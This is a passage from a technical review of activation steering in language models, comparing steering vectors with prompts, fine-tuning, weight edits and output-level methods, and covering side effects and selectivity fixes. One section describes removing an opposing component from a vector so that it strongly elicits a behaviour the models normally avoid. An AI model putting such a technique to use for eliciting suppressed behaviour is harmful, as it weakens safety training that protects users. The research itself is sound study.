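An altered state can affect later tokens through its keys and values, which stay in the model's cache for later tokens to attend to, and through the words it leads the model to write, which become part of the text. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that repeated pushes can build up across layers and tokens, and proposes changing the cached keys and values just once, before the model starts to write.

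In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) tested how much the cache contributes. He steered a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, to question its own work less often by adding a vector equal in magnitude to the hidden state at each paragraph break. On a set of school mathematics problems, steering that skipped the first few hundred tokens cut output length by 46% and accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Vitenko then took 789 steered answers to hard questions and ran the same text through the model with and without the pushes. The probability of the token immediately after a steered break changed by a median factor of 793. The pushes could affect the other tokens only through the cache, and 99.1% of those tokens kept between 0.8 and 1.2 times their probability without the pushes.

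So the cached states had little effect, at least when the pushes applied only to the 3 to 5% of tokens that end a paragraph. Vitenko cites other work in which steering at every token made the output incoherent after a few turns. His test also kept the words fixed, so it left out the second route, in which a push changes the words and they change what follows. If a push makes a paragraph open with "Therefore" rather than "Wait", the model will continue differently even though no trace of the vector remains.

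### Changing a state or forcing an answer

A steering vector that produces the right answer may have given the model a state to compute from, or it may only have made that answer more likely. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, built a task that distinguishes these two cases. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to read a sequence of moves and write down the position after each one.

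One version of the task is equivalent to turning and flipping a square card. Each position has a visible coordinate and a hidden bit. The visible coordinate records whether the number of quarter-turns and the number of flips are each odd or even, so it doesn't depend on the order of the moves. The hidden bit distinguishes two positions that are half a turn apart, and it does depend on the order. A quarter-turn followed by a flip leaves the card half a turn away from where a flip followed by a quarter-turn would. The model writes down both parts, but it can't find the hidden bit by counting moves.

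Shih and colleagues left the written hidden bit unchanged but edited its token's hidden state to encode the opposite value. If the model computes from that state, it should apply the next move to the altered position. It did so 91% of the time with the card and 80% of the time in a second version with different rules. Edits of the same rank to other parts of the state had this effect only about 2% of the time. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer usually changed to match, so the edit hadn't simply inserted a fixed answer.

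Next, they tested whether ordinary steering vectors work in the same way. They used function vectors, which combine the average outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. A Qwen model had to put verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model had to translate English into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten examples with shuffled answers, so "dog" might be paired with "gato" (cat), and the vector was supposed to make the model do the task anyway.

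As a reference, the researchers replaced the last token's state with the one from a correctly ordered prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one. With this replacement, each model answered all 64 prompts correctly. The table shows the gain from other interventions as a share of the gain from this one. Gain is the increase in the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative.

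| Change to the last token's state | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct state at the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector at the length of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The natural change is the difference between the model's states in the correct and the shuffled prompt. At its usual strength, the function vector was 77 times as long as this change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so it did not work by recreating the state the model would normally have at that point. Subtracting the vector again a few layers later removed the effect, so it had not set up a task state within those layers that could continue without it. In Qwen, vectors made for other purposes worked at least as well when scaled to the same length, while in Llama they had little or no benefit.

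The correct state may have failed because the researchers inserted it at an early layer, at only one token, and left the shuffled examples in place. If a model normally collects task information from the examples in later layers, the last token's state would contain little of it that early. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the natural task state may be spread over several tokens or form later. They also chose one task and one layer per model where steering worked well. But their comparison shows that successful steering can take a state far outside its normal range. Later layers may then respond in ways that tests on ordinary text would not reveal.

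### Parasite features

An intervention can change the output exactly as predicted and still work through a connection that the model doesn't normally use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when researchers copy a feature's value from one input to another to test whether the model computes that feature. The test can succeed by combining a direction that separates the two kinds of input with an unrelated direction that steers the output.

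Suppose one coordinate of a hidden state tracks the gender of a sentence's subject (−3 for a man, 3 for a woman) and a second tracks grammatical number (negative for singular, positive for plural). "The man" gives (−3, −1) and "the woman" gives (3, −1). If we replace only the component of the man's state along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the woman's, the man's state becomes (0, 2), and the model continues with a plural verb. In this example, the model's own computation doesn't use gender to choose between "is" and "are", but the result makes it look as if it does.

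Sutter and colleagues trained an intervention of this kind in Pythia-1b, a small language model, and it did make plural verbs more likely. They found a more realistic case in Llama 3.1 8B, where researchers had plausibly assumed that it represents carrying the one in addition. Copying a learned component from a sum without a carry into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such interventions worked well. But when Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions they had found, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, down from 99.1%. This is strong evidence that addition doesn't depend on those dimensions, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

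These tests copy values between inputs, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector to every input. Sutter and colleagues only speculate that probes and sparse autoencoders have the same problem. If they do, that would be another reason a good probe can make a poor steering vector. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports a related mismatch, in which adding a direction that detects a concept can suppress that concept in the output.

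### Latent reasoning

A push can also have much less effect on the output than its size suggests. Some models do part of their reasoning without words, feeding a hidden state back in as the next input. Huang and Qi (2026), in *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning*, compared models that reason through five such states with versions that write their reasoning out. They steered both kinds of model towards a different sentiment, political position or degree of truthfulness.

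In Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest push moved the hidden states slightly further in the latent version (13.4 standard deviations compared with 11.9 in a test on politics), but the output probability shifted only 1 to 5% as much. For sentiment, it shifted by 0.15 percentage points instead of 5.20. Probes could still detect the relevant information in the latent states, but changing it had little effect on the words.

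Huang and Qi suspect that the effect is lost when the model switches from latent reasoning to language. They found that the latent version's next-word probabilities changed 15 to 24 times as much at the switch as between latent steps, while the written version showed no comparable jump. However, the two versions have different weights, so something other than the style of reasoning may contribute. The gap was also less consistent in Llama 2 7B, whose latent version kept about 5% of the shift for politics, 26% for sentiment and 57% for truthfulness. A push that has little effect on its target can still do harm, as in one example where steering the latent states made the text repetitive without changing its political position.

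### Why inspecting the vector is not enough

Some side effects arise only after the vector has entered the network. In query steering, how attention shifts depends on the keys in the text as well as on the vector, so the same vector can do no harm on one prompt and make the model miss a crucial number in another. Engineers could not rule this out even if they knew every feature the vector contains. A fixed linear map to a later layer, like the one Ong and colleagues used for their forecasts, would not rule it out either, because the map is the same for every text. Engineers have to run the steered model on varied inputs to find such effects.

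The formula for query scores holds in any transformer with this kind of attention, whatever its size, so steering could redirect attention in large models too. How much damage this does there may differ greatly, because it depends on the keys and on how later layers respond. The scratchpad result is harder to generalise, because Shih and colleagues trained their models to write each position at a known place. A model writing an essay may have no single state that an engineer could edit so cleanly. Their results and those on parasite features show that such cases exist, but neither group measured how often they occur in everyday steering.

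## Comparisons with prompts, weight changes and output-level steering

Side effects count against steering through hidden states only if the alternatives have fewer. Prompts and fine-tuning can also make a model wordier or more agreeable than intended. A fair comparison applies each method to the same model with the same goal, then measures its effects on the same set of other behaviours.

### How each alternative acts

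A prompt adds tokens to the input, and later tokens draw on them through attention, each according to its own query. A prompt therefore affects some tokens far more than others. *Steer Like the LLM* measures this on responses that a model wrote under a steering prompt. It runs the same response through the model with and without that prompt and subtracts the hidden states. The push that the prompt gave to token $i$ of the response is

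$$\Delta_i = h_i^{\text{with}} - h_i^{\text{without}}.$$

Prompts that ask for sycophancy pushed the hidden states in layer 16 of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. The pattern was similar for other traits and models. A constant steering vector pushes equally hard at every token. If flattery depends on a few words, such as those that open a reply, a vector strong enough to change them is stronger than necessary everywhere else.

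A prompt also draws on earlier training, because developers train chat models to follow instructions while still answering the question.

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the model gives high probability to example responses. LoRA does this by adding a low-rank matrix to the weights, $W' = W + BA$, where $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ equally few rows. Both methods compare the model's output with the examples at every training step and correct changes that make the examples less likely. Computing a steering vector as a difference of means involves no such feedback. Training feedback covers only the examples, however, so fine-tuning can still damage the model's behavior on other inputs. *Steer Like the LLM* cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on ordinary tasks overrode some of a model's safety training.

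Output-level steering changes the scores from which the program picks the next token, and leaves the weights and the current hidden states unchanged. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* describes a version called SWAI, which starts from labelled texts, such as polite and impolite ones. SWAI scores each token by how much more often the token occurs in the target style than in the others, and divides by the estimated sampling error so that rare words don't score highly by chance. While the model writes, SWAI looks only at the tokens that the model already ranks near the top, picks those with the highest style scores, and adds a constant $\delta$ to their output scores. This multiplies their combined odds by $e^\delta$. In a test on reading level, the best $\delta$ was 1.5, which raises a group of favoured tokens from a combined probability of 10% to 33%.

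This kind of steering can affect later hidden states only through the words it selects. It also cannot select a word outside the top candidates, which partly protects fluency. However, a list of typical words seems better suited to style than to behaviours such as refusing a request or checking a calculation, which depend on more than word choice.

### From AxBench to SteerScope

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, set steering vectors beside prompts and fine-tuning on 500 concepts. The goal is to make a model bring a given concept into its answers to ordinary requests. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for expression of the concept ($C$), relevance to the request ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean

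$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

or zero if any rating is zero. An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. Of the methods that act on hidden states, only one could compete with prompting and fine-tuning. This was ReFT-r1, which learns a vector by gradient descent. Directions from sparse autoencoders did worse than a plain difference of means.

That score measures side effects only on relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison with a test suite called SteerScope, running 23 methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Eight methods derive an intervention from hidden states or existing features without training it on a goal, nine fit one by optimisation, and two use an auxiliary network to generate one from a description of the concept. The other four, used as baselines, are two kinds of prompt,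 LoRA and full fine-tuning.

SteerScope has 15 metrics. One is the rating for concept expression. Eleven measure side effects:

- relevance to the request, and fluency;
- exam knowledge, language understanding, simple mathematics and precise instruction-following;
- truthfulness and two kinds of social bias;
- how often harmful requests succeed, and how often the model refuses harmless ones.

The last three measure how well steering carries over to other languages, how many examples a method needs, and how much the choice of examples matters.

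Yang and colleagues measured each side effect as a loss relative to the unsteered model, divided by the metric's full range. They averaged the eleven losses with equal weight, so a combined value of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points. Most methods have a strength setting, which the group varied over as many as 14 values to plot a curve of side effects against concept expression for each method. The prompts, LoRA, full fine-tuning and one activation method have a single point each.

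For the methods with a strength setting, side effects generally grew as the concept became more prominent. On both models, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than the better prompt also caused larger combined side effects. Another language model wrote the baseline prompt for each concept.

The results for A-PSR show how much the ranking depends on what is measured. A-PSR steers hidden states at every layer and learns to imitate the effect of a prompt. It beats the prompt on AxBench's overall score. On SteerScope, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, but its combined side effects were 0.11 and 0.12 respectively, more than the prompt's.

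Equal weighting is arbitrary, so the group repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When every set of weights was equally likely, some method and strength beat the prompt on both counts in less than 0.2% of draws on either model. When the draws put most of the weight on a few metrics, this happened in 11% of draws on the smaller model and 8% on the larger one. An operator who cares about only one or two side effects could therefore find something better than a prompt, but few operators with broader concerns would.

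### The same concepts in five languages

A smaller experiment by Yang and colleagues shows the trade-off more clearly. They fitted each method on English examples, chose the strength with the best AxBench score, and tested the method at that strength on the same requests in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives changes on the 0-to-2 scales for the smaller Gemma model, relative to the unsteered model in the same language.

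| Method | Concept gain, English | Relevance loss, English | Fluency loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Fluency loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.08 |

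The difference of means is worse than the prompt in every column. It inserts about a third as much of the concept, and loses more than twice as much relevance and many times as much fluency. Outside English, its concept gain stayed at 0.31 but both losses more than doubled, perhaps because the small model is less robust in those languages.

Changing the weights reduced relevance more than prompting did. LoRA increased expression of the concept slightly more than the prompt but lost almost three times as much relevance. Full fine-tuning lost the most relevance of any method in the experiment, even though A-PSR expressed the concept more. Full fine-tuning was tested on only 13 concepts, compared with 50 for the other methods, because it takes a lot of compute. It was also tested with only one training recipe, and a shorter or gentler run might have kept more of the model's original behaviour.

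Methods with larger gains tend to have larger losses, so the fairest comparisons are between methods with similar gains. In two such pairs, the method that acts on hidden states lost more relevance. RePS, a vector trained on preferences between responses, raised the concept score by 0.92 points, close to the prompt's 0.96. It lost 0.48 points of relevance and 0.17 of fluency, while the prompt lost 0.11 and 0.01. LoRA and FLAS, which uses an auxiliary network to move hidden states in several small steps, raised the concept score by 1.08 and 1.06 points. FLAS lost 0.67 points of relevance and LoRA lost 0.30.

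### What could favour the prompt

Inserting a concept into an answer about something else pulls the answer off topic, so successful steering loses some relevance. But this can't explain most of A-PSR's side effects. In the table, A-PSR loses 24% of the range for relevance and 3% for fluency. If these losses hold across all 500 concepts, they account for only about a quarter of its combined score of 0.11, and the other nine metrics fell by an average of about ten percentage points.

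The task also suits prompts, because "Mention this concept" is easy to put into words and chat models are trained extensively to follow such requests. A prompt may do worse when the goal is harder to describe or conflicts with what the model learned in training. The prompt's wording also matters. Yang and colleagues also tested a fixed sentence telling the model to include the concept even if that made no sense. It gained 0.77 points but lost 0.30 in relevance, so not every prompt has side effects as small as those of the better prompt.

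The training data may have contributed to the other methods' losses. The model that wrote the positive examples was told to include the concept even if doing so made the text less coherent, so a method that learned those examples well would also learn some of the incoherence.

The choice of layer may also have put steering at a disadvantage. Every single-layer method intervened at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and later than the middle layers where steering usually works best. But layer 20 is 48% of the way through the larger model, and the prompt still performed better there. The choice of layer might therefore explain some of the difference-of-means result in the table, but not the overall ranking.

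The ratings are rough. In AxBench's check of its judge, five people scored 30 answers each. The correlation between people was 0.57, and between the judge and people it was 0.58, so the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, which is not very closely. Averaging over hundreds of concepts reduces this noise but doesn't remove a bias that affects the judge's scores for all answers of one kind. Most of the other side-effect metrics use questions with known answers, so the combined comparison depends less on the judge.

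### Where steering has the advantage

*Steer Like the LLM* reports that steering which imitates a prompt can do better than the prompt itself. The idea is to let the size of each push depend on the token's own hidden state:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\,v.$$

The direction $v$, the reading vector $w$ and the number $b$ are all learned in training. With $b = -1$, a token with a reading of 0.2 along $w$ gets no push, while one with a reading of 3 gets a push of $2\alpha v$. One version of the training makes the steered hidden states as close as possible to those that a real prompt produces. Another makes the prompted responses as likely as possible, without matching the hidden states. This second version sometimes works better when a single direction describes the prompt's effect poorly.

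Across three benchmarks, such models beat earlier activation methods, especially when the comparison included only coherent text. They also compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on a persona test. An imitation can outperform the prompt it copies because the engineer can train it only on cases where the prompt worked and can also increase its strength. In the table above, A-PSR ran at a strength of 2. If its training followed the usual scheme, in which a fully present trait counts as 1, that is twice the push the prompt would have given. This would account for both the larger concept gain and the larger losses. A comparison at strength 1 would show more directly whether the imitation itself has side effects that the prompt doesn't.

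Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian found a different trade-off in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, where they tried to control the topic, sentiment, toxicity and reading level of news summaries with steering vectors and prompts. Steering gave stronger control than prompting, but at high strengths it reduced the quality of the text, which prompting preserved. Combining a prompt with a vector at moderate strength gave the best balance. This may be because the prompt produces most of the intended change with little loss of quality, so the vector can stay at a strength that does little damage.

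Prompting does worst in models that never learned to follow instructions. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* tests SWAI on base models, which have had only the first stage of training. When asked to write at one of three reading levels, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 matched the requested level 37% of the time, barely better than guessing. SWAI raised this to 85%, and it raised accuracy on politeness from 57% to 77%. Perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, fell from 12.0 to 8.9 on the reading-level task but rose from 18.6 to 25.9 on politeness. These results show that output-level steering can help where prompts fail, but they are not a fair test of prompting in a chat model. SteerScope has no output-level method, so it can't show whether changing the output scores would have fewer side effects than a prompt or a vector.

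In the smaller Gemma model, some vectors applied at low strength raised exam knowledge scores above the unsteered level, though they weren't meant to affect them. When Yang and colleagues reversed the vectors, the gains vanished or turned into losses, which suggests that the gains depended on the vectors' direction and didn't come from small disturbances in general. These gains are still a form of entanglement, even though they are beneficial, and an operator can't assume that a vector for another concept will have the same effect.

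Steering vectors also have practical advantages. A difference of means kept a relatively large share of its full effect with only a few of the 144 examples, whereas LoRA and A-PSR needed more. Since its full effect was small, this is mainly useful for quick trials. A user can override a prompt with contrary instructions, but a vector is harder to override this way because it is outside the text. The Stanford NLP Group's *On representation steering* estimates that a vector adds about 0.0002% to the computation in a typical 7-billion-parameter model. A LoRA adaptor of rank 8 in one layer adds about sixteen times as much, which is still negligible, while a prompt adds tokens to every request.

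### Where the change is made and how it is found

A prompt and a difference-of-means vector differ in more than where they act. The same vector is added at every token, while a prompt's effect can vary from token to token, and only the prompt uses the model's training to produce a good answer. If the vector does worse, the reason may not be that it acts on the hidden states.

In statistical terms, the kind of change made to the hidden states is the form, and the procedure that finds its values is the estimator. Hewitt prefers gradient descent to differences of means, and part of his evidence comes from his own paper, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*. If trained vectors do cause less cross-talk, the estimator rather than the form caused some of the side effects in earlier experiments.

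SteerScope's results allow a rough check. It contains several methods that push along a single direction at layer 20 but find that direction in different ways. These are their English results on the smaller model:

| How the direction is found | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Training on example responses (SSV) | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
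| Training to detect and to produce the concept (ReFT-r1) | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Training on preferences between responses (RePS) | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |

All four rows use the same place and basic form of intervention, yet the concept gain varies by a factor of three. RePS achieves the largest gain with the smallest loss of fluency. It also beats SSV in every column, so the training objective matters as well as the use of gradient descent. Each method ran at its own best strength, so the rows show the balance each could reach rather than the effects of equally strong interventions.

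Steering at every layer also worked better than steering at one. S-PSR, the single-layer version of A-PSR, gained 0.78 points but lost 0.59 in relevance and 0.38 in fluency. A-PSR, which steers in the same way at every layer, gained 1.31 and lost less of both. Many small corrections may keep the hidden states closer to those the prompt would have produced, while a single layer has to supply the whole change at once.

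The comparison of LoRA with LoReFT, which learns a small edit to hidden states, comes closest to directly testing weight changes against hidden-state changes. On the smaller model, Yang and colleagues gave both methods a rank of 4, the same four layers, the same learning rate and the same number of passes through the positive examples. LoRA changed the weights that produce the output of attention, and LoReFT changed the states at the first five and last five tokens of the prompt. LoRA raised the concept score by 1.08 points and lowered relevance by 0.30 and fluency by 0.03. LoReFT raised the concept score by 1.21 points and lowered relevance by 0.42 and fluency by 0.04. LoReFT therefore had a slightly stronger effect and slightly larger losses, but the gap between it and LoRA is far smaller than the gap between it and the difference-of-means method.

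LoRA and LoReFT differed more in other languages, where LoRA kept 92% of its overall improvement and LoReFT kept 79%. This comparison covers only one pair of methods on one small model, and the two act on different tokens. Still, it suggests that editing hidden states can come close to editing weights in its immediate trade-off if both are fitted to the same outputs. The prompt lost much less relevance than either method, so better fitting has not fully closed the gap with prompting.

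### Weight edits that amount to steering

Some changes to activations can also be made by changing weights. Li and colleagues noted of their truthfulness method that adding a constant vector to activations is equivalent to changing a bias. If a feed-forward block ends by computing $Wx + b$, where $x$ is its internal activation, adding $\alpha v$ to the output is the same as replacing $b$ with $b + \alpha v$. The two versions therefore have identical side effects. The equivalence fails if the engineer steers only some tokens, such as those in the response, because the new bias acts on every token.

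A slightly larger weight change produces a push that depends on the input. Let $u$ be another vector and add the rank-one matrix $vu^{\top}$ to $W$. Then

$$(W + vu^{\top})x = Wx + (u \cdot x)\,v.$$

The push always lies along $v$, and $u$ sets its size. With $v = (4, 1)$ and $u = (0.5, 0)$, an activation of (2, 3) receives a push of (4, 1), one of (0, 2) receives none, and one of (−2, 1) receives a push in the opposite direction. If the dot product of $u$ with the activation is nearly the same for every input, the push is nearly constant again. The formula for A-PSR is similar but has a threshold, which prevents the push from reversing.

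A LoRA adapter of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ rank-one terms, which is why the Stanford NLP Group describes it as a slightly richer edit to activations. A weight edit can also remove a direction. If $r_1$ is a unit vector, replacing $W$ with $W - r_1r_1^{\top}W$ removes the component along $r_1$ from everything that $W$ writes into the residual stream, although other layers can still write along that direction.

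An experiment from November 2026 shows how easily people can mistake one kind of edit for another. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B's mathematics by changing its weights directly. Astra could read and edit the weights and run the model a limited number of times, but it used no gradient descent. It found that Qwen often repeated itself until it ran out of space. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, 85 of the first 96 test answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra found that the feed-forward blocks of layers 15 and 19 were writing a direction associated with repetition, and it edited their weights to weaken that direction.

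The edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. Qwen's score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The share of mathematics answers that ran out of space fell from 93% to 33%.

The MIT group called this weight-space programming. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, San Diego, shows that the edit is equivalent to steering. It pushes activations along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations, as in the rank-one formula. Astra also followed the usual steering procedure by making pairs of short texts with and without repetition and using them to construct the direction.

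Wang and colleagues then made the edit more effective without changing Astra's direction. They trained the vector $u$, which they call a sensing vector, to set how strongly the edit pushes at each activation. They also found that Astra's short artificial texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real answers did. This may be because real answers with and without loops also differ in other ways, such as problem difficulty, which artificial pairs can hold constant.

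The edit also helped outside mathematics, with IT之家 reporting that Qwen's score on a test of precise instruction-following rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. Repetition had probably been spoiling many kinds of answer. When the MIT group tried the same approach on the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, which rarely repeated itself this way, its MATH-500 score rose at best from 6.8% to 7.7%. Pushing along one direction had reduced Qwen's repetition, but it did not give Gemma mathematical ability that it lacked.

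*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2026) applies the logic of a steering vector to a model's weights. An engineer fine-tunes the model once towards a behaviour and once towards its opposite, subtracts one set of weight changes from the other, and adds the difference to the model or subtracts it. This is a difference of means with weights in place of hidden states, and both sets of weight changes come from training on outputs. In tests on sycophancy and deliberately induced misalignment, the changes often generalised further than activation steering did. An engineer can scale the difference like a steering vector, but adjustable strength is easier to arrange with hidden states, because a server that runs one copy of a model for many users can add a different vector to each request without changing the shared weights.

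## Trials of methods meant to make steering more selective

Testing a fix for steering also tests an explanation of its side effects. If overlap between feature directions causes most of them, a push that avoids the overlapping directions should reduce them. If the cause is mixed contrast data, separating the mixture should help. Neither fix should do much about links that the model computes in later layers. In earlier trials, making personality vectors orthogonal left most of their side effects in place, while keeping attention on the focus tokens recovered most of the capability lost to query steering.

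### Weighting the damage by direction

Putting vectors at right angles protects only the traits that someone has made a vector for. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to protect all features at once. Let $h$ be the hidden state before steering and $x$ the state after it. Steering moves the reading along a feature direction $f$ by $f \cdot (x-h)$. They define collateral damage as the average square of this movement over all features other than the target:

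$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f \cdot (x-h))^2\right] = (x-h)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(x-h), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[ff^{\top}].$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the feature directions are spread. Where many features point roughly the same way, a move in that direction disturbs many features at once. If the directions were spread evenly, the disturbance would depend only on the length of the move, and the best method would be to rotate the state straight towards the target.

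Suppose the target lies along (1, 0) and there are two other features, along (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.18 & 0.24 \\ 0.24 & 0.82 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The obvious push, (1, 0), raises the target reading by 1 and moves the other two readings by 0.6 and 0, so the damage is 0.18. Adding (1, −0.29) instead raises the target reading by the same amount but moves the others by 0.37 and −0.29, which lowers the damage to 0.11. No push that raises the target reading by 1 can bring the damage to zero, because the second coordinate would have to be both −0.75 and 0 to keep the other two readings unchanged.

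Nobody has a full list of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues need a substitute for $\Sigma$. They considered building one from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, but this requires a good autoencoder for every layer and ignores that some features tend to occur together. Instead, they use the average of $hh^{\top}$ over ordinary text, which penalizes moves more heavily in directions where hidden states are usually large. But a feature that rarely occurs in ordinary text adds little to this average, so the method puts little penalty on disturbing it, however important it may be.

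Their algorithm, COAST, requires the steered state to keep its original length and to reach a chosen cosine with the target direction. (In two dimensions these conditions leave at most two possible states, so the example above lets the length vary.) COAST starts from the state plain rotation would give and finds the direction in which the damage falls fastest. It removes any part that would break either condition, takes a small step, and repeats.

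Nguyen and colleagues steered four chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to change how they responded to a standard set of requests. They measured how often the change appeared and tested capability on 100 questions from each of six benchmarks. At equal steering success, models steered with COAST had up to 20% higher accuracy than models steered with plain addition. COAST slowed the models by 0.9 to 4%.

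This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of $\Sigma$, because COAST also replaces addition with rotation. The comparison with plain rotation does. These are averages over the full range of steering angles, in percent:

| Model | Success, rotation | Success, COAST | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
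| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

Weighting the damage by direction made almost no difference, so most of COAST's advantage over addition must come from the rotation. Only the benchmark of mathematical word problems improved in all four models, by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that COAST sometimes did slightly worse than rotation because its steps were too large. It is also possible that the uneven spread of features causes little of the damage, or that average hidden states are a poor guide to that spread.

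They do report that accuracy falls as collateral damage rises, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks in the Qwen model. But the data points come from different steering strengths, and stronger steering would increase the damage and lower accuracy even if the damage did not cause the loss. A better test would hold the strength fixed and compare several choices of $\Sigma$. It would also measure social behaviour, where Siu and colleagues found the largest side effects and which these benchmarks hardly cover.

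### Splitting a vector into parts

COAST takes the target direction as given, so if that direction mixes politeness with formality, COAST will steer towards the mixture. Hiramatsu and colleagues address the problem of mixed contrast data by trying to separate such mixtures.

The method starts with the hidden states of every response token in two sets of texts, one with the trait and one without. It pairs each state from the first set with the most similar state from the second and subtracts. This gives thousands of small steering vectors, whereas a difference of means gives only one. A sparse autoencoder with only 16 dictionary directions is then trained to reconstruct each difference as a sum of positive amounts of about four directions. The model is steered with each direction, and a judge model describes how the answers changed. The directions kept are those that are relevant to the trait,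 have the described effect on new prompts, and don't duplicate each other.

In one test, they contrasted biomedical answers with ordinary assistant answers, using Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B at two depths each. At the deeper layer in Qwen, the biomedical difference-of-means vector split into directions for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. They then steered 128 new answers with each direction, had a judge name the main concept steering had added to each answer, and measured how similar the names were. The average similarity was 0.33 to 0.46 for the separate directions, versus 0.14 to 0.21 for the original vector.

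Some of this improvement comes from the selection at the end. When the group put randomly chosen individual differences through the same selection, these also became more consistent, though usually less so than the autoencoder's directions. Singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds a few directions at right angles to each other along which the data are largest, did about as well as the autoencoder and scored higher in three of the four biomedical settings. But its directions stood for different concepts and didn't become more specific when the group extracted more of them.

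A second test gives more direct evidence that mixed contrast data weaken steering. The group made a vector for a broad behaviour that both models normally avoid, and found that some of its parts represented avoiding that behaviour. They removed one such part from the vector by projection.

The table shows how strongly the behaviour appeared on a benchmark scored from 0 to 1.

| Model and layer | Unsteered | Original vector | Part removed |
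|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen, later | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Llama, middle | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama, later | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

In three of the four settings, the original vector left the behaviour unchanged or slightly reduced it. Removing the opposing part helped in both middle layers, and by a lot in Qwen. The vector may have contained this opposing part because texts that show the behaviour also tend to discuss why it is wrong. An engineer who saw only the original scores could easily have concluded that the behaviour has no usable direction.

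These results all concern the target behaviour, and Hiramatsu and colleagues didn't measure whether the cleaned vector has fewer effects on other behaviours. The method used 8,192 prompts and responses from each dataset, while a difference of means can work with a few dozen. It also relies on judge models at nearly every stage. The parts it produces vary with the sample, the random starting point and the number of directions allowed.

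### Dictionary directions have side effects too

If steering had unintended effects only because directions mix concepts, steering with a single direction from an autoencoder's dictionary should change only the intended concept. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, tested this on MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 directions on a middle layer and had a language model describe what activates each one. Only 288 of the descriptions reliably predicted when their direction would be active.

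One trial tested a set of well-described directions by generating reports for 7,906 X-ray studies with and without steering along each direction. A judge model scored changes to the described concept separately from all other significant changes. In about 35% of cases, nothing changed. Even the most selective direction changed its own concept and nothing else in only 11.3% of reports. Several directions changed something else in more than half of the reports while hardly affecting their own concept. In one report, steering along a direction that was supposed to represent notifying someone of a finding by telephone added a collapsed lung and a second collection of fluid, but did not add any mention of a telephone call.

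Some of these side effects may be legitimate. Steering towards fluid around the lungs also added partly collapsed lung tissue to the report, but the two often occur together, so the model may have been applying a correct medical association. The count may also be too high, because if the original report says only that nothing has changed, any more detailed report will seem to differ in many ways. The group also used the same strength for every direction, which may have been too strong for some and too weak for others. But these explanations don't account for why steering along a telephone direction made the model report a collapsed lung that wasn't there.

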